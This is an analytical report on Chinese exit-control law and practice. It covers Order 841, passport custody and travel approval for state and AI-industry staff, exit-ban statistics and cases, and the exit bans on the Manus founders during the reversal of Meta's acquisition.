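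The clearer legal basis may still matter, because it should make a ban easier to propose and to defend within the government. An official at the Ministry of Commerce who finds an unlicensed transfer can now cite a provision that names both the ministry and the violation. Before, the official would have had to rely on item 5, which is vague and does not mention technology. If the authority discloses its reasons, the barred person also has something specific to contest, such as whether the technology needed a licence.

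The regulation may affect more people through their employers than through the border police. Chen, Duan and Xie advise companies to check their employees' trips as part of export-control compliance. Song and Guan recommend pre-departure checks that vary by role, and they list AI researchers among the staff who need particular attention. A cautious legal department could easily respond to that advice by requiring employees to get permission for every trip, even though Order 841 doesn't require private companies to do so.

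### Official reassurance and public alarm

Officials from the Ministry of Justice, the Ministry of Public Security and the National Immigration Administration presented the regulation at a press briefing. According to Song and Guan, the officials said it mainly fills gaps in three areas: the safety of Chinese travellers, the entry of foreigners and the agencies that handle travel documents. Technology is not one of the three, but in the answer Zhitongcaijing carried, officials mentioned people who leave China and then illegally transfer technology abroad, alongside travellers whom criminals lure into gambling and fraud schemes. This does not quite match the text, because the officials described transfers that happen after departure, whereas the technology ground requires a violation that has already taken place.

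Many people in China saw the regulation as a threat to ordinary travel. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), which reprints a Globe and Mail report, quotes a Beijing resident who began to panic only when social media filled with warnings about 15 September. Another said colleagues were discussing whether to apply for new passports before then. The state-run Global Times accused foreign media of spreading alarm and described the rules as a refinement of existing ones. In the week before the rules took effect, the Cyberspace Administration of China also said they were aimed at illegal cross-border activities.

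For most tourists, the assurance is probably accurate, at least about exit bans. It helps AI researchers less, because whether their activities are illegal depends on an incomplete catalogue and a vague definition of export. The consultancy Trivium, quoted by ABC News, saw the regulation as a further sign of how seriously China takes the transfer of important technology and technical knowledge. Dylan Loh, a political scientist at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, said the regulation would "send a message" about leaks in sensitive areas.

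Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore was more worried about how officials would interpret the regulation. In an AFP report published by The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), he said that security and criminal activities "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted" and that only actual cases would show outsiders how China uses its power.

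As of early December 2026, no exit ban under the technology ground was publicly known. The late-September report about relatives of AI workers described a requirement to get permission to travel, not exit bans. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that the ministry has not used the power, because less than three months have passed and Article 6 lets the authorities keep a ban secret even from the person it affects.

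## The rules on holding passports and approving trips

Public-sector employers in China have long held staff passports and required approval for trips, mainly under Communist Party and police documents rather than statutes. Before 2002, anyone who wanted an ordinary passport had to gather extensive paperwork and pass a "political examination", according to Human Rights Watch (2025). In late 2002 the Ministry of Public Security began issuing passports on demand, and most of the country now has this system, but Xinjiang, Tibet and 13 Tibetan or Hui prefectures never got it. The main rules on private travel by state personnel date from 2003, which suggests that the government wanted to keep controls on its own staff that it had just relaxed for most other people.

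### How the public-sector system works

Universities and research institutes base their travel rules on four central documents. Sun Yat-sen University's 2014 rules for its leading officials cite the central documents from 2004 and 2014, and the Shanghai Jiao Tong University School of Medicine's 2019 rules cite the other two.

| Document | Issuer | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| No. 13 of 2003 | Ministry of Public Security series | Interim rules on private travel abroad by state personnel |
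| No. 26 of 2004 | The Party's Central Commission for Discipline Inspection and other bodies | Closer control of travel by Party members and officials |
| No. 14 of 2014 | The Party's Central Organization Department, which manages officials' careers | Closer supervision of travel by leading officials |
| No. 20 of 2015 | Central Organization Department and Ministry of Public Security | A campaign against people who obtain or keep private travel documents in breach of the rules |

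The employer first decides which staff to register. Under the Shanghai University of Electric Power's 2019 rules, the Party organisation department sends the names to a higher Party committee and to the city's exit-entry bureau. The bureau then knows whose passport applications need the employer's consent. Article 6 of the National People's Congress' *Passport Law of the People's Republic of China* (2006) provides for this step by requiring state functionaries to present additional documents when they apply for an ordinary passport. Once registered staff have the passport, they hand it to the employer and must ask for it back before each trip.

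Employers select people for registration mainly by rank. The Chinese Academy of Surveying and Mapping's 2019 rules cover officials at division level and above, the heads of companies the academy controls, and classified personnel. They also cover anyone else whose work involves national security, state assets or industry secrets. Registered staff may normally make one private trip a year and other staff two. The academy generally refuses private trips by people in the most sensitive classified posts.

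Some universities also use expertise to decide whose passports to hold. Zhejiang University of Finance and Economics' rules cover academics from associate professor level upwards, members of government talent programmes and younger scientists whom the state has recognised for outstanding contributions. The university is in Hangzhou, as are DeepSeek and Alibaba, so the city's AI companies are not the only employers there that restrict people because of what they know. The university also holds travel permits for Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, so staff cannot use them to leave the mainland while it has their passports.

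### The spread to teachers and hospital staff

Holding senior officials' passports has long been common, but Human Rights Watch found that the practice has spread to lower-level employees, including those at schools, universities and hospitals. The authorities say it prevents corruption and leaks of state secrets. Neither reason fits schoolteachers well, since few of them handle secrets or large sums of public money.

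Passport collection was already spreading beyond senior officials by 2018. *當局強制收繳公民護照* (Yang Xiangwen, 2019), an article in the human rights magazine Bitter Winter, describes a hospital in Ningxia that had to collect the passports of all its staff. When many of them objected, police looked up when and where each employee had obtained a passport. The article also reports that a state-owned company in Hubei penalized nearly 20 employees who missed the deadline for handing in their passports, with measures including Party warnings, demotions and fines of 500 to 5,000 yuan. The Hubei account comes from an unnamed employee, and the magazine is strongly critical of the government, but the universities' own rules confirm that passport custody reaches well below senior officials.

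Travel approval covers even more people. Beijing Forestry University's 2023 rules require current staff, including those on contracts, to apply before private trips, while retired staff file a form. Under Guangzhou University's 2024 notice, all staff must apply for each private trip, even to visa-free countries, and may not change the destination or dates without permission. The university generally rejects requests to attend academic conferences as its employee on a private trip, so a professor who wants to present a paper abroad must use the separate procedure for official travel.

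### Classified personnel

The approval requirement for classified personnel has a clear statutory basis. The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) defines state secrets as matters with a vital bearing on national security and interests. The authorities must identify them through a legal procedure, and only a limited number of people may know them for a given time. Science and technology is one of the fields the law lists.

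Anyone whose post gives access to state secrets counts as classified personnel, and the law divides them into core, important and general personnel. Order 786 (2024), the State Council's regulation implementing the law, makes the employer responsible for identifying such posts and vetting candidates. Before a trip abroad, the employer's personnel department and secrecy office give an opinion, and whoever has authority over the person's appointment or official travel then decides. The traveller must attend secrecy training and report on the time abroad. The law requires the authorities to refuse any trip they believe would harm national security or cause major losses to national interests.

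Zhang wrote in *China to tighten its state secrets law in biggest revision*, a South China Morning Post article about the draft, that state employees with access to classified information would need approval to travel, even for a period after leaving the job. NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024) shows that the previous law already required approval for people in classified posts. The revision added travel abroad to the restrictions on people who have left such posts. Until a cooling-off period ends, they may not travel abroad or take a new job in breach of the rules.

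The employer decides how long that period lasts, and neither the law nor Order 786 specifies a number of years. Xie Decheng (2021), in *涉密型雇员流动的法律规制*, reported the periods the national secrecy authority had set before the revision: two to three years for core personnel, one to two years for important personnel and six months for general personnel. Xie, a legal scholar at Northwest University of Political Science and Law, objected that employers could choose the longest period to protect their own commercial secrets, and thought it unfair that people received no compensation. The 2024 law promises benefits or compensation to classified personnel whose rights it restricts, but leaves the details to other rules.

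Xie gives an example of an employer using the period to try to get someone back. In 2018 a private company hired a researcher from an aerospace propulsion institute in Xi'an and raised the researcher's salary from 120,000 yuan a year to a million. The institute said the researcher was important classified personnel with a two-year cooling-off period, and asked an arbitration commission to order the researcher to return and serve it there. Xie thinks people don't have to spend the period with their old employer, but found that some state-owned defence companies also believed they did. Xie also writes that people who have moved to a new employer rarely keep the secrecy promises they made to the old one.

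A private AI company can have classified personnel too. Companies that integrate classified information systems or develop weapons need a secrecy qualification, and Order 786 normally requires the staff who do classified work to be Chinese nationals. If an AI company built a classified system for the military, the engineers on that project would need approval to travel, but colleagues who train its public chatbot would not, unless their posts also gave them access to state secrets.

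The authorities could also try to classify a lab's unpublished training methods. Someone with the power to classify them would have to set a secrecy level, a time limit and who may know them. The lab would then have to keep the methods off unprotected computers with internet access and follow special procedures before any foreign employee could see them. It would also have to check its publications for secrets, which would be a serious burden for a company like DeepSeek that publishes its models. The state can avoid these burdens by requiring approval for researchers' trips without classifying their work.

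### Whether a private company may hold a passport

Article 2 of the Passport Law forbids any "organization or individual" to "illegally seize a passport". Article 15 allows courts, prosecutors, police, state security organs and administrative supervisory authorities to seize a passport when a case requires it, but it does not list employers. The word "illegally" leaves a company some room to argue that it is only storing a passport that the employee handed over. The law contains no specific penalty for an employer that seizes a passport. Its penalties cover fraud, forgery, the sale of passports and misconduct by passport officials.

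Article 9 of the Labour Contract Law forbids employers to withhold workers' identity cards or other documents when hiring them, and Article 84 lets labour authorities order employers to return withheld documents. Article 84 is not limited to new employees, which matters because a company might argue that Article 9 does not protect someone it hired years ago.

Consent is probably a company's best defence for holding an employee's passport. If the employee signs a contract clause and hands the passport over, the company has not obviously seized it. But the employee may have agreed only for fear of losing their job, and the company has no clear right to keep the passport once they ask for it back. Chinese law does let companies restrict senior technical staff through agreements not to join a competitor for up to two years. Employees receive compensation for this, and Xie notes that courts can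 award 30% of their average pay if the contract names no sum. No similar provision lets a private company hold a passport, with or without payment.

A company with classified personnel has a stronger reason to control their trips, but it does not clearly have a right to keep their passports. The State Secrets Law and Order 786 require approval for travel but do not mention holding passports. Public employers rely on Party and police documents to justify holding passports, and a private company would have to show that those documents also apply to it.

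Officials may also instruct a company to collect passports, and few Chinese companies would refuse. The instruction does not add the company to the list in Article 15. If the police need a passport for a case, they can seize it themselves, and if the holder refuses to hand it over, they can ask the passport office to declare it invalid. An employee whose company collects their passport also has less protection than someone whose passport application is rejected. If the passport office rejects an application for not meeting the rules, it must give written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision. A manager who cites an official instruction does not have to show it to the employee.

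Under the published rules, a private company that keeps an employee's passport against their wishes is probably breaking the law. But a DeepSeek engineer who complained to the labour authorities might get the passport back but lose their job. The complaint could also prompt officials to seek a formal exit ban.

### The legal basis for travel approval at AI companies

*China tightens exit controls on top AI talent amid US tech rivalry* (MLex, June 2026) attributes the new restrictions to the Exit-Entry Administration under the Ministry of Public Security but names no document. The restrictions reportedly apply to founders, elite researchers, top engineers and senior executives at companies including DeepSeek and Alibaba.

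Order 841 cannot have been the original basis for these restrictions, because the government published it almost two months later. It would be a poor basis even now, since its technology ground requires a violation, while the people in MLex's account seem to need approval because of their importance to AI. Song and Guan also write that the regulation doesn't create a general requirement for public officials to get approval before leaving China, so it is hard to read it as creating one for private employees.

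The 2003 rules apply to state personnel, a group that excludes most people at private AI companies. Song and Guan use the Supervision Law's definition of a public official, which includes managers of state-owned companies and public research institutions. They add that a person's actual duties matter more than the type of employer. A state fund's investment in DeepSeek therefore does not make the company's engineers public officials. A professor who also runs an AI start-up would still be subject to the university's rules.

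In practice, the police could easily extend the public-sector system to AI companies by adding a lab's researchers to the lists they already keep of people who need an employer's consent. Passport offices would then treat an engineer at Alibaba much as they treat a university dean. This would fit MLex's account, but no published rule provides for it. Under the Legislation Law, a ministry's own rules may not reduce citizens' rights without a basis in a law or in a State Council regulation, decision or order.

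The best remaining candidate for a legal basis is item 5 of Article 12, which allows exit bans on national-security grounds. A central department could argue that its power to forbid someone to leave includes the milder power to require approval for each trip. But item 5 requires a decision about whether particular people may pose a danger. If the department required approval for everyone in a certain job, it would not be making that assessment unless it had considered each person before putting them on the list.

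The reported requirement for spouses and children is even harder to justify. Song and Guan say that Order 841 does not automatically restrict relatives, but they are discussing relatives who apply for foreign nationality or residence, not holiday travel. The State Secrets Law requires approval only for classified personnel themselves. Some officials must report when a spouse or child moves abroad or becomes a foreign citizen, but Song and Guan mention no rule that the spouse must ask permission for a short trip. The families of AI executives may therefore face tighter travel controls than the families of many officials.

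If the authorities have put the approval requirement in writing, they have not published it, so researchers cannot check who is on the list, which office decides, how long the restriction lasts or how to appeal. The government may want secrecy because foreign recruiters could use a published list to choose whom to approach. But without a published rule, a researcher who is refused permission to travel cannot tell whether the company is following a legal order or a request it is afraid to ignore.

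### Missing approval and exit bans at the airport

A researcher with a valid passport but without the employer's approval can still lawfully leave China if no authority has imposed an exit ban. *841 号令深度解读* (宋 and 管, 2026), the Chinese version of Song and Guan's commentary, also treats failure to collect a passport from central custody as usually an internal matter. The employer can let such a traveller leave by returning the passport. If the traveller is under an exit ban, the employer can only lobby the authority that imposed it, because no one else can lift it.

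The rules are less clear for classified personnel. Because a statute requires them to get approval to leave, officers could arguably stop an unapproved traveller under item 6 of Article 12, which covers people whom other laws forbid to leave. Officers would need to know that the traveller holds a classified post, which the police can learn from employers' registration lists. If the police keep a similar list of private AI researchers, officers might question them or call their employers before letting them through. A researcher who missed a flight for that reason might never learn whether there was an exit ban.

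## Counts of exit bans and cases of business figures

China does not publish a complete count of people under exit bans, and the Ministry of Public Security did not reply when Reuters asked for one in 2023. Researchers instead estimate the number from court documents, foreign governments' files and news reports, but these sources miss most of the bans that ministries impose on security grounds.

### Searches of the court database

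Most estimates rely on China Judgments Online, the Supreme People's Court's public database of rulings. For its 2023 report, Safeguard Defenders searched the database for the Chinese phrase meaning "restriction on leaving the country" and counted the matching documents from each year.

| Year | Documents that mention exit bans |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 4,845 |
| 2017 | 12,653 |
| 2018 | 15,473 |
| 2019 | 29,844 |
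| 2020 | 38,707 |

The count stops at 2020 because cases take about two years to reach the database. The table counts documents rather than bans, and a single ruling may bar several people from leaving or use the phrase without barring anyone. By one estimate, courts upload only about 60% of criminal judgments. Many documents have also disappeared from the site after being uploaded, including sensitive ones and others with no obvious reason for removal.

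Safeguard Defenders acknowledges these gaps and emphasizes the eightfold growth more than the totals. The growth figure could also mislead, because the count rises whenever courts upload more rulings, even if they impose no more bans. The share of each year's documents that mention exit bans would be a better measure.

A Reuters search of the same database, reported in *China's exit bans multiply as political control tightens under Xi* (Pomfret and Woo, 2023), found an eightfold increase in cases mentioning bans between 2016 and 2022. Safeguard Defenders had already found an eightfold increase by 2020. If the two searches measured the same thing, there was little further growth in the next two years, though missing documents could also explain the matching figures.

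Pomfret and Woo found no cases in the database that involved foreigners or national security, but such bans are not necessarily rare. When a ministry bars someone under item 5 of Article 12, no court makes a ruling, and courts keep most cases involving state secrets out of the database.

The closest thing to an official count comes from the Supreme People's Court, which reported in 2019 that 34,000 people who could pay their court-ordered debts but refused to had come under exit bans between 2016 and 2018, 54.6% more than in the previous three years. *Exit regulation in the People's Republic of China* (Song, 2022) dates the figure slightly differently, to the three years ending in March 2019. The Safeguard Defenders search found 32,971 documents for 2016 to 2018, which is roughly the same scale. But the court's figures show much slower growth than the search results do, which is a reason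 to doubt that the number of bans really rose eightfold.

The newest count covers 2024. Landinfo's *Kina* (2025), from the research unit serving Norway's immigration authorities, cites The Economist's finding that China issued over 54,000 exit bans that year, up from about 24,000 in 2023. The Financial Times found in the court's data that the number of people facing travel restrictions had grown every year since 2018, according to a summary in OODA Loop's *‘Pervasive sense of fear’*. The Economist's figures and the table above, read together, would instead suggest that bans fell sharply after 2020 and then more than doubled in a single year. The sources probably differ because one series counts documents, another bans and the third people, so combining them into one trend would be misleading.

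Safeguard Defenders estimates that at least tens of thousands of people are under exit bans at any time. Its estimate rises to millions if it includes restrictions on whole ethnic groups, but those restrictions mostly work through passports. In Tibet, for example, the authorities began in 2012 to confiscate the passports of all residents, about three million people, and did not return or replace them. Only a few residents could still go abroad, on government-approved official trips. These restrictions are not exit bans because no authority had to decide each Tibetan's case individually.

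### Why most counted bans concern debt

Safeguard Defenders found that of the 126,829 documents from 2017 to 2021 that mentioned exit bans, 125,575 (about 99%) came from civil cases, including commercial disputes, unpaid debts and divorces. According to Landinfo, The Economist also found that nearly all the published bans arose from civil disputes. In many, creditors wanted to keep the owners of struggling companies in China until they paid. Such bans used to fall mainly on tycoons, but courts now often impose them on ordinary businesspeople, including foreigners.

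An exit ban costs a creditor far less than pursuing a debtor through foreign courts, and it puts pressure on a debtor who wants to travel. The state also made these bans easier to enforce in 2016, when the Supreme People's Court signed agreements with more than 40 government bodies and state companies to share blacklists of debtors, and the Ministry of Public Security agreed that police would carry out the resulting bans. Safeguard Defenders considers this a possible reason for the growth in the database.

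Readers can therefore infer very little about technology security from a rising total. If the Ministry of Commerce barred 200 AI engineers from leaving China in one year, the bans would probably not appear in the statistics, because the ministry's decisions are not court rulings. Even if they did appear, they would make up less than 1% of an increase like that of 2024, which was about 30,000. For the same reasons, a fall in the total would not show that AI researchers had become freer to travel.

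Some observers give security more weight. Landinfo reports that the Australian foreign ministry's sources in China named national security and unpaid debt as the main reasons for exit bans in 2023. This is compatible with the court data if the sources meant bans imposed by ministries and police, but it doesn't show how many of those bans there are. John Kamm, whose Dui Hua Foundation has negotiated over Chinese prisoners for decades, attributed the rise partly to tension between Beijing and Washington, though he added that no single explanation covers all the cases. That tension may well explain some bans on Americans, but it can hardly explain the bans in tens of thousands of debt disputes, most of them between Chinese parties.

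### Counting foreigners

For *Exit Ban Risk When Doing Business in China*, Chris Carr and Jack Wroldsen, who teach at California Polytechnic State University's business school, used freedom-of-information laws to request records from the United States, Canada, Australia, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. They then added cases from English and Chinese news articles. They avoided Chinese court records.

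Carr and Wroldsen found at least 128 foreigners whom China had barred from leaving between 1995 and 2019, including 44 Canadians, 29 Americans and 18 Australians. Canadians may outnumber Americans because of how each government kept or released its records. The two wanted to study only civil business disputes, but several agencies gave them totals without details. They could confirm a business dispute in only 41 cases, about a third, and suspect there were many more.

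The count is certainly too low. It averages about five cases a year, and many people never tell their embassy because they fear making things worse or damaging their employer's business in China. Kamm said in July 2025 that he knew of 30 to 40 Americans who were then unable to leave, more than Carr and Wroldsen found for the whole 25 years. He thought his own figure was almost certainly an underestimate too.

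In the study's business cases, the authorities generally seemed to follow the law and the application procedure, which counts against the common view that local officials ignore the rules to help local companies. Most of the people barred from leaving were senior executives, although a few held lower positions. Most cases arose in the largest cities and on the coast, where foreign companies do most of their business.

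The procedure favours the Chinese company. In *Why Contract Disputes in China Can Lead to Hostage-Taking and Exit Bans* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), Wroldsen explains that the company can ask a court for a ban without the foreign executive knowing. A banned executive can still travel within China. In what Wroldsen calls commercial hostage-taking, the company instead locks an executive in a hotel or conference room until someone pays. This is illegal, but the police are often reluctant to intervene in what they see as a private dispute over money. Wroldsen and his colleagues have documented over 100 hostage-takings and business exit bans combined, a total that cannot be compared with the 128.

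### What individual bans were for

The basic purpose of an exit ban is to stop a suspect from fleeing, but many of the best-documented bans were used to put pressure on someone other than the person banned.

Richard O'Halloran, an Irish businessman, went to China voluntarily in 2019 to deal with a dispute between his employer, an aircraft-leasing company based in Ireland, and its Chinese investors. Chinese authorities had found that the company raised money from the investors illegally. O'Halloran was not involved and joined the company only later, but he was barred from leaving China for about three years. His Irish lawyer said the authorities asked O'Halloran to pay $6 million himself to help secure his departure. They lifted the ban in January 2022, after the company agreed to pay the investors.

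This ban was meant to collect money that O'Halloran did not owe. He was in China representing the company, while the people who could authorise the payment were abroad. The Civil Procedure Law's rule on company debts allows such bans, and courts have interpreted it broadly.

Bans on relatives can be even more effective. Chu Shilin, a Shandong businessman suspected of embezzling $6 million, fled to Canada in 2012. In August 2015 Chinese prosecutors barred his son and daughter-in-law from leaving China. Chu returned in January 2016, and the ban on the couple ended. Prosecutors in Haikou used the same method that year against Yun Jian, a former tax official living in New Zealand. They first barred his wife from leaving, and officers caught her trying to leave a week later. When Yun still refused to return, prosecutors extended the ban to his sister and brother. He gave himself up in July, about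 three months after the first ban.

Daniel Hsu, an American citizen, was unable to leave China for more than four years, from 2017 to 2021. The authorities wanted his father, the former chairman of a Shanghai company, to return from the United States and face corruption charges. Police first held Hsu for six months at a location they chose outside the normal jail system and accused him of having been his father's accomplice in the 1990s. They also made him call his father and urge him to return. Hsu was able to leave after negotiations between the Chinese and American governments. Two other Americans, Cynthia and Victor Liu, spent about three years under exit bans because their father was wanted in China, and officials admitted to them that the bans were meant to lure him back.

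In other cases the purpose is less clear. In July 2025 the authorities stopped Chenyue Mao, an American citizen who works in trade finance at Wells Fargo, from leaving China. The Foreign Ministry said she was involved in a criminal case and had to cooperate with the investigation, according to *This Week in Asian Law*, a digest from the US-Asia Law Institute at New York University. "Involved" could mean the police suspected her of a crime or wanted her as a witness. The criminal ground in the Exit and Entry Administration Law covers suspects and defendants, not witnesses, so if Mao was only a witness, the police would have needed another legal basis.

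There is stronger evidence that the authorities have kept people in China as sources of information. A lawyer who advises Taiwanese companies told Safeguard Defenders about a client who could not leave because of links to a former official under investigation for corruption. The client was neither a Communist Party member nor from the mainland, and the case had not yet reached the prosecutors.

In March 2023 officials raided the China office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients, and detained five local employees. The Foreign Ministry said the firm was suspected of unlawful business operations. Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that a Singaporean executive at the firm was also unable to leave China that year. The authorities may have imposed the ban to secure a witness, stop a suspect from fleeing or put pressure on the firm, but their reason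 can't be determined because neither the firm nor the police would comment.

### How long the bans lasted

The bans on Chu's and Yun's relatives lasted three to five months, while those on O'Halloran, Hsu and the Lius lasted three to four years. The length seems to have depended on how quickly the person under pressure gave in, or on when two governments reached a deal. No court overturned any of these bans, and none ended because the barred person had served a fixed term.

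The sample is biased. Embassies and newspapers publicise foreigners' cases, while the known Chinese cases come largely from anti-corruption campaigns whose successes the authorities like to advertise. It also overrepresents bans that have ended, because the full length of a ban still in force is unknown. The typical ban on a Chinese citizen could therefore be considerably longer or shorter than those in the sample.

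Exit bans imposed over technology may last longer than most of these cases suggest. O'Halloran's employer could pay, and Chu could fly home. But if a ministry bars an AI researcher because of what they know, nobody else can meet its demand, and the reason for the ban remains until the knowledge is out of date. A Chinese citizen also has no foreign government to negotiate for them. A ban meant to make a founder cancel a foreign deal would be an exception, because it could end as soon as the founder complied.

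The bans are also hard to evade. Landinfo quotes the Australian foreign ministry's view that it is "very unlikely, probably almost impossible" for someone under a ban to leave. But Wroldsen mentions escapes by jet ski, in a tanker ship and in the boot of a car, and the activist Xiang Li crossed the border illegally in 2017 and reached Thailand. Few researchers with a family and a good salary would take such risks, especially as they might never be able to return.

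### From one executive to a whole profession

These cases leave little doubt that China can keep a particular executive in the country for months or years, even one who has done nothing wrong. They are much weaker evidence that it could do the same to everyone who knows how to train a large AI model.

If the border system can process more than 50,000 new bans in a year, it can also process the names of a few thousand AI researchers. Deciding whose names to send would be harder. In a debt case, the creditor identifies the debtor and applies to the court. A ministry that wanted to bar a profession would have to make its own list of researchers and update it as people changed jobs, finished doctorates or moved into AI from other fields. Item 5 would also require a decision about each researcher.

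O'Halloran, Hsu and the Lius were also all in China when the authorities acted, whereas some AI researchers are already abroad.

The confiscation of passports in Tibet is a closer precedent for controlling a large group. It suggests that a government trying to keep a whole profession in the country would rely on passport custody and travel approval, and reserve exit bans for a few individuals. The comparison is limited, though, because Tibetans live largely in regions under heavy police control, whereas AI researchers work for many private companies that depend on foreign customers, suppliers and conferences.

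The bans on these executives and relatives also did not depend on the barred person doing any useful work. The investors needed O'Halloran only to be in China. A state that keeps an engineer in the country for an AI project also needs the engineer to do good work.

### Companies' reactions and the official reply

Foreign companies have responded mainly by sending fewer people or preparing them better. Wells Fargo suspended all work travel to China after the ban on Mao. Lester Ross, a lawyer in China who has handled exit-ban cases, told Reuters in 2023 that more companies were asking how to reduce the risk. A columnist in the South China Morning Post wrote that almost every executive he had spoken to had a story about an exit ban on themselves or a friend. These stories are better evidence of widespread worry than of the number of bans, since several executives may have been talking about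 the same friend.

Surveys of whether foreigners would travel to China are small, and their respondents were self-selected. While China was still under Covid restrictions, Carr and Wroldsen used LinkedIn to ask foreigners with business ties to China whether they would go there once the restrictions ended. Eleven of the 20 who answered publicly said they definitely or probably would, compared with 13 of the 34 who answered privately. Some of those who answered privately said they feared being "canceled" whatever they said in public. In June 2021 the magazine ChinaFile put a similar question to 121 China specialists, of whom about 54 were likely to go, 48 were unlikely to and the rest were unsure. None of the polls separated exit bans from other reasons to stay away, such as the detention of the Canadians Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor.

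Wroldsen recommends that companies build trust with Chinese partners and watch for disputes before they reach a court. More drastically, a company can change its line of business or move to another country. A foreign bank can do this fairly easily, but a Chinese AI lab cannot keep its staff out of China, and trying to move them abroad may trigger an exit ban.

The Chinese government says its exit bans follow the law. The Foreign Ministry said this about the Liu siblings, as Song reports, and in Mao's case it also cited the needs of a criminal investigation. The state-run Global Times published an editorial defending the practice after Mao's case became public.

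Carr and Wroldsen's finding that courts generally followed the rules in business disputes partly supports this reply. But the rules require little of the authorities, and O'Halloran's case shows that a manager can lose years over a debt he neither owed nor caused. The reply is less convincing for the Lius. Even if the authorities could name a legal ground for keeping them in China, officials had told the siblings that the real target was their father.

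## The exit bans on the founders of Manus

The best-documented exit bans in the AI industry are on Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, the chief executive and chief scientist of Manus. Journalists have named both men and the agency that summoned them, and followed the case until the authorities apparently let them go. But no official notice is known to mention the bans, and the published notices deal only with the company's sale to Meta.

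| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | Manus joins Meta | Company statement |
| 8 January 2026 | The Ministry of Commerce announces an assessment of the sale | Official statement |
| March 2026 | The NDRC questions Xiao and Ji, who then learn that they may not leave China | Unnamed sources |
| 27 April 2026 | The NDRC announces an order to undo the sale | Official notice |
| June to August 2026 | Earlier investors arrange to buy Manus back for about $2 billion | Unnamed sources |
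| 11 August 2026 | Manus announces that it will soon be independent again | Company statement |
| 1 September 2026 | Manus resumes independent operations | Company statement |
| By 8 October 2026 | The authorities lift the restrictions on both men | Unnamed sources |

### The move to Singapore and the sale

Butterfly Effect, the parent company of Manus, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). In March 2025 it released Manus, an AI agent that independently carries out tasks such as browsing the internet and writing reports. The group already had a company in Singapore. Zhang (2025), writing for the Chinese business site TMTPost, reports that it was registered in August 2023 and owned by a parent company in the Cayman Islands.

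American rules helped push Manus out of China. An investment by the Silicon Valley fund Benchmark led to questions from the US Treasury, and Manus moved to Singapore almost immediately afterwards, according to Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn’t over. Manus may have just done it wrong*. By July 2025 all three co-founders had moved abroad and the parent company had reportedly cut all its jobs in China, according to The Star's *Manus AI’s ‘de-China’ playbook is a trap* (2025).

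Meta bought Manus five months later, partly for its people. According to Stanciuc's *China would not let Meta keep Manus* (2026), the announcement promised that the start-up's "exceptional talent" would join Meta's team. The Internet Governance Project's *Identity Engineering* (2026) argues that the sale especially alarmed the Chinese government because it set a precedent for other founders, who might also benefit from China's talent pool and supportive policies and then leave for the United States.

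### The summons and the order

The Ministry of Commerce acted first, saying in January that it would work with other agencies to assess whether the deal complied with the rules on export controls, technology trade and outbound investment, according to China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026). The ministry has published no finding that Manus broke any of these rules.

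In March the NDRC called Xiao and Ji to a meeting in Beijing, although both were based in Singapore. The Financial Times first reported the story, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). Officials asked about possible violations of foreign direct investment rules involving the group's companies in China. Two of the three people said that after the meeting Xiao and Ji learned they could not leave China during the regulatory review but could travel within the country, according to OODA Loop's *China reviews $2bn Manus sale to Meta*.

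A Foreign Ministry spokesperson said they were not aware of the matter, according to a March headline linked in Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026). This was not a denial, and the ministry would not normally be involved in such a decision. The number of people affected is slightly uncertain. The March reports name two founders, while Hoje Macau's *Manus* (2026), a summary of a later Financial Times report, refers to Xiao and other managers, including Ji. Neither account names the third co-founder, Zhang Tao, among those who could not leave.

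The order to undo the sale is much better established than the bans, because the NDRC announced it. The announcement, carried in Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), is a single sentence in which the office for reviewing the security of foreign investment prohibits the acquisition and orders the parties to revoke it. It gives no reasons and does not mention the founders. In *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026), Kenneth Zhou, a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, identifies the legal basis as the Foreign Investment Security Review Measures, in force since 2021. He thinks this is probably the first publicly reported use of the measures to prohibit a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector.

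The transaction formally took place outside China. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, a legal analysis, notes that the buyer was American and that the only publicly visible company on the selling side was Singaporean. But the NDRC prohibited the acquisition of the "Manus project", a term broader than any one company. That wording and the questions about the group's companies in China suggest that officials regarded Manus as a Chinese business regardless of where its parent was registered.

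### Which law could have supported the bans

No authority has publicly named the legal ground for the bans. Order 841 did not yet exist, so the most likely basis is the national-security ground in item 5 of Article 12, which does not require a violation. Living in Singapore would not have protected them if they were still Chinese citizens.

It is less clear which department would have made the decision. The NDRC belongs to the State Council, as item 5 requires, but it does not ordinarily stop people from leaving the country. It could have asked the Ministry of Public Security or the Ministry of State Security to impose the bans.

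The foreign investment rules are a weaker basis. The 2021 measures allow regulators to make an investor sell shares or assets and restore the situation that existed before the investment, but they do not provide for exit bans. They are also ministry rules, which cannot support a ban under item 6. The ground for criminal suspects would have applied if the police had opened a case against the founders, but no such case is publicly known.

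There may have been no formal decision at first. The sources describe what the two men learned after a meeting, and no published account describes border officers turning either of them back. An oral instruction might have been enough to keep them in China. Later reports in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao use the term *biankong*, or border control, which suggests that officers did have their names. This report calls the measures exit bans, as is usual, but the evidence that they were formal is indirect.

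### Undoing the sale

*Blocked Manus deal* (Siew, 2026) notes that by the time of the order, Manus's investors had received their money and some of its staff were reportedly already working for Meta. Many observers doubted that anyone could still reverse the deal, but Meta chose not to contest the order.

*Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reports that at the start of June, Meta barred Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data systems and stopped Meta employees from using Manus for internal projects. The founders were then trying to raise $1 billion for a buyback. According to *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (The Business Times, 2026), The Information reported later that month that the original investors planned to buy the company back for $2 billion, and that Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated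 in China.

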